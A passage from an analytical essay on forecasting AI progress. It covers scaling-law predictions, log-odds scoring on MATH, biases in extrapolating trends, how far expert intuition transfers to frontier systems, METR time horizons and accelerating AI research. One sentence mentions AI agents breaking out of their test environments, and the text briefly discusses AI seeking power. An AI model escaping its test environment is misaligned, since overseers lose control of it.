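where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is computing power, and A and α differ between tests. If a tenfold increase in computing power halved −ln Q, for example, a score of 25% would rise to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power, with an average error of two percentage points over 12 tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics called GSM8K. But Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored within five points of chance, because those results were too noisy. Their method therefore works best when an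 ability has already begun to show.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have a way round this problem. They make each question easier by giving the model a hint, such as part of a worked solution, and vary the size of the hint. Small models that score almost nothing on the original test then get some questions right. The researchers fit one curve to model size and hint size together, and read off the forecast for a large model with no hint.

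In one experiment, researchers forecast a model's score on GSM8K from the results of smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The ordinary method's forecast was 13 points below the true score of 25.9%, while a new method, which gave the small models hints, came within three points. For this forecast, the hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word the small model wrote. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

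The method needs hints from a solution or a stronger model, so it would be of little use for problems nobody has solved. All of these methods also work best when the future model differs from past ones only in scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training after the main phase can change task scores substantially without any more computing power in the main phase. This happened on MATH when Google trained PaLM further to produce Minerva.

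### The MATH forecast in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains at different points on a scale. Log-odds are often better. If p is the score, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and 2.2 at 90%. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.81 from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12%, which is also two percentage points, is a gain of only 0.20.

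Some evidence supports using this scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that scores at a given hint level followed an S-shaped curve as computing power increased. On the curve they fitted, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to the log-odds. In percentage points, progress on such a curve looks slow, then fast, then slow again, even though the pace of research hasn't changed.

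The contest forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it rose to 50.3%. The actual gain was about 7.5 times the forecast gain in percentage points, but about 3.9 times in log-odds. The table divides the actual gain into the steps that led to Minerva.

| Change in the best MATH score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast gain | 5.8 | 0.67 |
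| Actual gain | 43.4 | 2.61 |
| – from the old record to PaLM | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| – from extra mathematical training | 24.8 | 1.66 |
| – from voting among 64 answers | 16.7 | 0.69 |

The choice of scale therefore explains part of the error, and new techniques explain the rest. Voting alone added slightly more in log-odds than all the progress the forecasters had expected that year. It added 17 percentage points because the extra training had already brought the model to the steep part of the curve. The same gain in log-odds would have raised the old record of 6.9% by only six points.

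The forecasts for the four years, though, imply fairly steady yearly gains of 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88 in log-odds, so the forecasters don't seem to have been adding percentage points mechanically. They expected a total gain of 2.68 by June 2025, but Minerva's result in June 2022 was already a gain of 2.61, so their main mistake was underestimating the speed of research.

The choice of scale mattered more for the MATH paper's estimate that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40%. That estimate came from extending a straight line through two scores in percentage points. Extending the same two scores in log-odds gives about 10^19 parameters. That is still millions of times as many as PaLM had, so the paper's conclusion that increasing size alone would not be enough holds on either scale.

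### How people extend a trend

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers describe earlier experiments in which people typically continued such a series as if it were growing at less than a fifth of its true rate. A quantity that doubles five times becomes 32 times as large, but someone who assumes a fifth of the true growth rate will expect it only to double.

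Early in the US coronavirus outbreak, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46% on average. In another experiment, the researchers told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Those who estimated the number at three-day intervals up to day 15 gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the number on day 15.

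Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which more than 80% of the people asked to estimate case numbers thought that others would guess too low, but guessed too low themselves. Giving people the doubling time helped more than giving them a daily growth rate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people also did much better with graphs on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line.

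The same mistake could produce large errors in AI forecasts. Suppose a time horizon has just doubled from 30 minutes to an hour in four months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach eight hours in a year, but someone who expects it to grow by 30 minutes every four months will predict only two and a half hours.

However, professional AI forecasters are used to doubling times and logarithmic graphs. The expert panel's forecast for time horizons in 2026 matched an older, slower exponential trend. The Metaculus forecasters expected too much growth in computing power, which has grown exponentially for decades. The bias is therefore a better explanation for gut reactions than for careful written forecasts.

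Anchoring is a different mistake, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people the average earnings at a company over 48 or 49 months and asked them to predict the next month. Predictions were too low when earnings had been rising and too high when they had been falling. The trends were straight lines, so trouble with exponential growth can't explain the result. When the trend was unbroken, people who saw the figures one month at a time predicted better than those who saw them all at once, apparently because they anchored on the latest figure instead of the average.

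AI forecasters often anchor on the current record, which Hypermind displayed beside its questions. A recent jump can pull forecasts too high, as seems to have happened on FrontierMath after OpenAI announced o3. Kusev and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated shallow trends, so anchoring on the last score doesn't always make forecasts too low.

### Several improvements at once

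Todd names four sources of progress that he expected to continue through 2028, and all of them have so far:

- training on more text with more computing power;
- rewarding models for correct solutions;
- letting a model spend longer on each answer;
- building software around the model so that it can use tools and carry out long tasks.

Someone who specialises in one kind of improvement may forecast it well and still underestimate the combined effect of several. Suppose a model scores 10% on a test, and three improvements each add 0.7 to its log-odds. One would raise the score to 18%, two to 31%, and all three to 48%. Each looks more impressive than the last because equal steps in log-odds add more percentage points as the score approaches 50%.

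Steinhardt guarded against this mistake by listing possible improvements, but adding up their gains can produce the opposite mistake. Two techniques may correct the same errors, and then the second adds little.

Developers also put more effort into a benchmark once it becomes popular. Scores on a new test are mostly a by-product of general progress, but later developers collect similar problems, train on them and look for the best way to present the questions. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites research showing that such training can make scores look more predictable while mixing in a trend over time unrelated to scale. Forecasters who extend the early scores may miss the effect of this extra effort, and those who expect it can still overestimate it, as the AI Digest respondents did for SWE-bench Verified.

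### The direction of the errors

Only some of these causes always make forecasts too low:

| Cause | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| Treating exponential growth as a straight line | When the quantity is growing | – |
| Assuming that nobody will find a better method | When forecasting a record | – |
| Extending a line in percentage points | Usually when scores are low | Usually when scores are high |
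| Anchoring | When a rise is steep | When a quantity is falling, a trend is shallow or a score has just jumped |
| Misjudging tasks with many steps | When small gains on each step go unnoticed | When success on single steps is impressive |
| Misjudging combined improvements | When the forecaster considers only one | When the improvements overlap |
| Developers' attention to a benchmark | When forecasting its score | When treating the score as a measure of general ability |

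Ignoring new methods can only make the forecast of a record too low, because developers can keep using the old method if a new one does worse. By contrast, a straight line in percentage points eventually passes 100%. If a score has gone from 60% to 80% in a year, the line reaches 100% a year later, whereas the same gain in log-odds gives 91%.

When a job has many steps, people can overestimate an AI system and later underestimate how quickly it will improve. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will probably succeed in a demonstration of any one step, so a viewer may conclude that it is nearly ready to do the job. If the job has 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the system will complete it about once in 170 attempts. This is partly why self-driving cars did well in tests years before companies could remove the driver. If accuracy on each step then rises to 99%, the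 system will complete the job on more than one attempt in three, and someone used to its failures will be surprised by the sudden improvement.

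## Whether intuition formed on past systems holds for frontier systems

Experts who find a claim about the next AI systems absurd got their sense of what is absurd from earlier systems. Their past errors count against that reaction only if the causes of those errors still affect their judgment. People who think they do can set out a transfer argument in four steps:

1. Experts' sense of what AI could soon do has often been wrong.
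2. Frontier systems differ more from past systems than those systems differed from their own predecessors.
3. Intuition learned from experience becomes less reliable as new cases differ more from the familiar ones.
4. Therefore, an expert's feeling that a claim about frontier systems is absurd deserves less weight than it otherwise would.

Experience with one kind of case often fails to carry over to another. For example, a nurse who has worked only with adults would do badly in neonatal intensive care, where some signs of infection are the opposite of those in adults.

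The conclusion doesn't support any particular claim about AI. It only limits how far an expert can reject a prediction because it sounds incredible, and this applies equally to the predictions that AI will abolish ageing by 2030 and that AI will kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's version and Steinhardt's

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in 2017. He recalled that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people usually say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and that this feels much the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty. Experts also judge difficulty by their current tools,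 and few of them know as much as the leading group, whose knowledge determines when the breakthrough happens.

Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, so they can't show how often experts make this mistake. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs at the time scored between 50% and 60%.

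Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress behind its forecasts of distant dates. But both answers seem to have been correct. The best score on Winograd schemas was still about 71% in early 2019, though a program reached 90% later that year. The panel's specific predictions were therefore better than its casual manner suggested, which fits Steinhardt's view that experts do better when they have to commit themselves.

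Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about *when* AI will do something. Steinhardt was more concerned with *what AI systems will be like*. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, warned that machine learning systems can quickly come to look different from their predecessors. In 2022 he developed the point with an example from traffic: 10,000 cars might get along a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 at once might take over an hour. He then listed four such changes in AI:

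- Around 1995, cheaper storage made it practical for programs to learn from large collections of data.
- Around 2015, faster hardware made neural networks with many layers practical.
- In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.
- In 2021, researchers described "grokking". They trained a network on artificial mathematical problems, and after 1,000 steps it got every training example right but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps it suddenly began to improve on new problems, and by a million it got nearly all of them right.

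Anyone who had watched the last experiment for only 10,000 steps would have had good reason to conclude that the network could only memorise.

The gaps between these changes shrank from 20 years to five to one, so Steinhardt expected more of them. He saw that this was a problem for forecasting by extending trends, because one trend was that other trends were breaking more often. He admitted he had probably favoured recent and memorable examples. He also thought experimental findings often hold surprisingly well for later systems. Six months later he used trends, among other evidence, to forecast the next year's MATH score, and the actual score was close to his median forecast. The score of a new kind of system can therefore still be predictable.

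### Measuring how different a system is

The transfer argument relies on frontier systems differing *more* from past systems than earlier generations did from each other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for making such comparisons. Unlike a rise of one degree Celsius, a gain of one percentage point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement in ability or an enormous one. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because equal steps in log-odds on MATH needn't be equal steps in mathematical ability. *General capability* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would transform the world, while a higher success rate after that would matter much less.

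If Lewis is right, nobody can show by measurement that the latest advance is larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But the transfer argument doesn't depend on that claim, only on a difference that matters to the intuition in question. OpenAI made GPT-3 mainly by enlarging GPT-2, whereas developers now also reward models for correct solutions, let them reason at length, give them tools and use them to help build their successors. A person who formed an opinion of AI by chatting with a model in 2023 has no experience of most of this.

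Specialists who work with every new model are in a much better position. They may have used a system's predecessor a few months earlier, so their intuition about the next release is based on fairly recent experience. They have much less basis for intuition about AI that outperforms every human expert, because nobody has worked with such a system.

Specialists outside the leading companies also lack some of the relevant experience. Anthropic, for example, redacted key evidence from METR's assessment, saying it could speed up other developers. An outsider's intuition therefore comes largely from public models and published results. Insiders have more evidence, but much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

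### How far one miss should lower trust

Suppose someone is 80% sure that an expert's intuition about AI is reliable. Events that the expert considers 5% likely will happen 5% of the time if the intuition is reliable and 30% of the time if it isn't. Then one of these events happens.

An 80% chance that the expert is reliable is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The event was six times as likely if the expert was unreliable, so the odds fall by a factor of six, to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. Another such event, independent of the first, lowers the odds to 1 to 9, or 10%.

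When an event of this kind fails to happen, trust rises slightly. The chance of that was 95% if the expert was reliable and 70% if not, so the odds improve by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. It takes about six of these non-events to offset one event that happens. For a list of 20 independent events, each of which the expert considered 5% likely, the results are:

| Events that happened | Trust afterwards |
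|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 5% |

Three surprises out of 20 leave trust close to where it started. But someone who heard only about the three surprises, and not about the 17 events that didn't happen, would lower their trust to less than 2%. This is roughly the position of anyone who judges experts by published stories of surprise. (The uneventful cases must be ones to which the expert really gave about 5%. Nobody earns trust by correctly doubting that AI would move the Moon.)

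The effect of a miss also depends on how often an unreliable expert would be wrong. If the events happened 10% of the time for such an expert instead of 30%, one surprise would lower trust only from 80% to 67%, and offsetting it would take about 13 non-events.

Misses count for less when they have a common cause. Suppose two of the events depend on the same technical advance. Once the first has happened, the chance of the second might be 60% if the expert is reliable and 80% if not. The second event then lowers trust in the expert from 40% to 33%, rather than to 10%. The misses on the 2022 tournament's four AI tests were related in this way. An expert who thought AI couldn't do original mathematics might have been astonished by dozens of solutions this autumn, but largely because of that one mistaken belief. Correct forecasts of little change can also have a common cause. If companies are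 slow to adopt AI, it will have little effect on employment or economic output, so a forecaster who expected little change in both deserves less credit than for two independent successes.

Lower trust in an intuition also weakens its support for a Moorean shift. Suppose a listener gives an argument's premises a 60% chance but finds its conclusion only 1% likely. As a rough rule, the listener could use the 1% if their intuition is reliable and the 60% if it isn't. The combined estimate is then 13% with 80% trust in the intuition, 36% with 40% trust, and 54% with 10% trust.

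But using this rule means accepting the 60% as sound, and that figure may also depend on intuition. Someone who finds it plausible that a very capable AI would try to gain power has no more experience of such systems than someone who finds the idea ridiculous. The record of surprise is therefore a reason to trust both feelings less. It is a reason to trust the argument over the listener's reaction only where the premises have better support than a sense of what is plausible, such as experiments on existing models.

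### Errors about dates and errors about what AI is like

An expert who was wrong about the year of AI's first olympiad gold medal may still understand what AI systems are like, just as an architect who is bad at predicting when the builders will finish may still know whether the building will stand up. Many of the recorded forecasting errors are about dates and scores, while many of the claims that people find absurd are about what an AI would want or be able to do.

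This objection counters much of Yudkowsky's version, which is about dates, but it is weaker against Steinhardt's. Experts have also been wrong about what particular kinds of system can do, as Hofstadter and LeCun were about language models.

Other judgments of this sort have held up so far, including Patel's view that models lack basic learning abilities. Another is that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, which METR found. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often argues against expectations of sudden change from AI, told reporters that this finding didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America. He said so after seeing the result, so hindsight may have helped. But the weakness has a known cause. Developers can easily reward a model for correct code or a correct sum. Rewarding it for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because success is hard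 to define and slow to confirm. An intuition with an explanation like this deserves more trust than a bare feeling that machines can't do such things, because people can check whether the explanation still applies to the next system.

### Errors in both directions

Experts expected too little of AI on MATH and too much of it in radiology. Errors in both directions are a reason to move an expert's extreme judgments closer to 50%, but they give little reason to adjust judgments already near 50%.

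Suppose an expert gives a claim a 1% chance, which is −4.6 in log-odds, and the expert's past estimates have usually been wrong by about 2 in log-odds, as often too low as too high. The correct probability is about equally likely to be 6.9% or 0.14%. These average 3.5%, which is a reason to more than triple the expert's 1% even though the errors are unbiased. The same reasoning lowers 99% confidence that AI will soon do something to 96.5%.

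Errors in both directions therefore make it harder to call any claim about AI absurd or obvious, but they don't make a strange claim probable. A listener who raises their probability for such a claim from 1% to 3.5% still thinks it is almost certainly false, although 3.5% may be high enough to justify precautions if the claim is about a catastrophe.

### Correcting a known bias

A forecaster whose predictions are always too low by the same amount can correct them by adding that amount. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes, and Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for most 2025 benchmarks were close to the results. Both are evidence that experts can learn to predict AI.

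However, correcting forecasts by their past error works only if the error stays about the same size. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, the actual gain on MATH was 3.9 times the forecast gain in log-odds. Suppose that in July 2022 someone had multiplied the contestants' original forecast gain for the following year by 3.9. Starting from Minerva's 50.3%, they would have predicted a score of about 91% for June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%. The contestants' original forecast was again too low, but this time the gain was only about 1.4 times what they had expected.

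Cotra had the same difficulty in 2026, when she raised a forecast that seemed too low and may have raised it too far. Forecasters can learn that their forecasts are usually too low much sooner than they can learn how large the error is.

### Relying on trends instead

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend beat the individual participants. A person could therefore ignore both expert intuition and the arguments against it, and follow the trends. This is often good advice on questions with a long series of past results.

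But following trends can also lead to conclusions that many people find absurd. In November, the best public models had a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, around September 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it will pass 2,000 hours in mid-2030. Anyone who finds it ridiculous that AI could complete half of such year-long software tasks by then has to explain why the trend will break, which means relying on their own judgment of the technology again.

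Some of the most disputed claims also have no suitable series to extrapolate. Benchmark scores, for example, don't show whether AI will endanger humanity. One person could extrapolate from the 12,000 years in which people survived every disaster, and another from the rising abilities of AI. Both trends are real, so choosing between them takes judgment about which is relevant.

### Accuracy and views on catastrophe

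*What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the same tournament's 38 resolved short-run questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. It found that the correlations were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

The tournament participants' errors about the near future were apparently unrelated to their beliefs about the distant future, so asking the best short-run forecasters is unlikely to settle the debate about AI risk. This doesn't refute the transfer argument, because a correlation of this kind can reveal only differences between people. The participants shared an error about AI progress, and comparing them with one another couldn't show whether that error also affected their views on risk.

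The test was also weak. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed very little, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with beliefs about risk.

### Where experience could have taught experts something

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an intuition, regular cues and enough practice with feedback, give different answers for different judgments about AI.

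| What the expert judges | Are there regular cues? | Is there practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on a benchmark next year | Often, until someone finds a better method | Yes, within months and on many tests |
| The year of a distant milestone | Nobody has identified reliable ones | Perhaps one or two results in a career |
| What a kind of system can never do | Only with a proof or a well-tested theory | Only when the claim turns out to be false |
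| AI's effect on the world | Some, in how organisations adopt technology | Slow, and other causes obscure it |

Benchmark scores come closest to meeting both conditions. A specialist who wrote down a guess before every release could check dozens of guesses a year. Most of the good forecasts so far came from people who also used trends or other people's estimates, so they don't show that anyone has developed a reliable intuition for scores. Benchmarks also saturate. MATH did so in less than four years, and skill at predicting its scores was then of little use unless it carried over to harder tests.

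Judgments about distant dates fail on both counts, which may be why the answers in the AI Impacts surveys depended so much on how the questions were worded.

Experts who claim that AI can never do something get misleading feedback. They may grow more confident each year that no system does it, and the first clear evidence comes only when one does. A researcher can hold ten such beliefs and learn nothing about nine of them over a whole career.

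People who aren't AI specialists may have the most relevant experience for judging AI's effects on the world. A hospital manager has seen how long staff take to adopt new equipment, while a machine learning researcher may have seen only how well the equipment does in tests. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial showed that practical experience doesn't guarantee good judgment about AI.

Nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction. People can learn from smaller accidents, such as AI agents breaking out of their test environments, but they have to judge how closely those resemble a much larger disaster. An intuition that such a disaster is impossible may still be correct, but neither it nor the intuition that disaster is inevitable has a track record showing that it deserves trust.

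### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters can correct for their past errors only while the lessons from those errors still apply. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so the pace of progress may be changing.

The table shows how much time horizons would grow under different doubling times, from the old seven months to the 3.6 months Kinniment and colleagues found in November. In its last row, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

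| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |
| 3.6 months, then steadily shorter | 14 times | about 1,400 times |

A forecaster still using the old seven-month doubling time would predict only a third of the growth that a 3.6-month doubling time implies for the coming year. One who had already switched to four months, the pace of many recent models, would predict only slightly too little. The November figure alone therefore gives little reason to revise the most recent correction.

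Growth that keeps accelerating would be much more dangerous to a forecaster. After a year, the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 1.4, which is too small to notice because METR's choice of tasks alone often introduces a twofold error. The older task set also measures long tasks unreliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. After two years, the rows differ by a factor of more than 13. A forecaster who expected a steady trend could therefore seem to be right for a whole year and be badly wrong the next.

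So far the time horizons don't clearly show such an acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, already put growth at about ten times a year, which is the same as doubling every 3.6 months. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing power on rewarding models for correct solutions. By November, growth had neither slowed as the post expected nor sped up much. (The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the close match may be partly luck.)

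METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence of acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews at the company and studied internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR got a lower estimate when it included other companies' models, which it said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

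The result also surprised Lifland and colleagues, who had an explicit mathematical model of AI progress. They examined several possible reasons for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion. Such a search is possible because an explicit model's assumptions are written down, but the model can still omit things its builders overlooked.

Readers interpreted METR's assessment differently. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, less than a year away. He saw the speed-up as confirming what had obviously been happening.

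In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. That acceleration requires a feedback loop in which each step is strong enough: better models must do more research work, that work must increase total research effort, and the extra effort must produce still better models.

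Davidson found the first of these links much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the link from extra work to total effort, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress has already doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still come later. He also raised his estimate of how much progress extra effort brings, though only a little if AI's own work explains most of the speed-up. This is a sensible way to handle surprise, because he mostly changed only the beliefs that the evidence bears on.

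### What well-informed people still dispute

The best-known case for expecting continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, people can judge AI's effects from the long history of other technologies, even if the systems are new.

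Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that this framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities improve. Slow adoption of AI in radiology and uneven gains from AI in software companies support this expectation.

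The most prominent forecasts are decades apart, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
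| Superforecasters on the expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050 |

For the panel, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for a date on the assumption that the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. After allowing for this, the experts' dates imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before AI's mathematical results of the autumn and METR's assessment of Anthropic,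 so its members may since have changed their minds.

The panel's answers also give reason not to assume that experts find dramatic claims about AI absurd. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to agriculture's, and a further 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Someone who dismisses such outcomes as ridiculous is relying on a personal reaction that the average expert on the panel doesn't share.

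Kapoor and colleagues' view is compatible with some of the early dates, because AI could replace the best researchers at one company in 2027 while most hospitals, courts and factories changed slowly. They mainly disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether AI that greatly outperforms people could get round those delays, for example by designing robots or running new companies itself. People have little experience of that from past technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have founded a non-profit, STABL, to study what limits AI's effects on society, and they list the prospects for recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need better evidence.
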